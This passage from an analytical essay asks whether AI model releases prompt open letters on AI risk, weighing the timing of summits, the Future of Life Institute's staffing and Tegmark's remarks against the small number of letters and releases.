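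In September 2023, Tegmark did not want another letter either. When Albergotti asked whether the world needed one soon, he replied that the ideas were already available and that politicians now had to act, and he pointed to the British summit in November. At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute repeated its demands for audits, licences and the registration of large computing facilities, also with the summit in mind. Tegmark thought that AI was advancing about as fast as he had expected and that the danger might be very near, so the lack of a new letter is weak evidence of how worried he was.

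An organisation with more staff can also produce letters more often, regardless of which models companies release. The institute had a part in three of the ten letters, and in March 2026, after its staff had grown, it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* only five months after the October statement.

Political dates can't explain all the letters. No summit or vote was due in the last week of March 2023, which makes the pause letter stronger evidence of alarm at an advance in AI than the 14-day gap after GPT-4's release does alone. *Pacing the Frontier* had no obvious political occasion either. The most plausible explanation is that progress in AI increases the number of people willing to sign, while an organiser, a quarrel, an accident or a summit determines when somebody asks them.

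The evidence that new models set off the letters is thin. Ten letters and five releases are too few for a reliable statistical test, and the letters share organisers and signers. Only one letter names a newly released model in its demand. The table also leaves out letters that were drafted after a release and then abandoned, which organisers rarely discuss.
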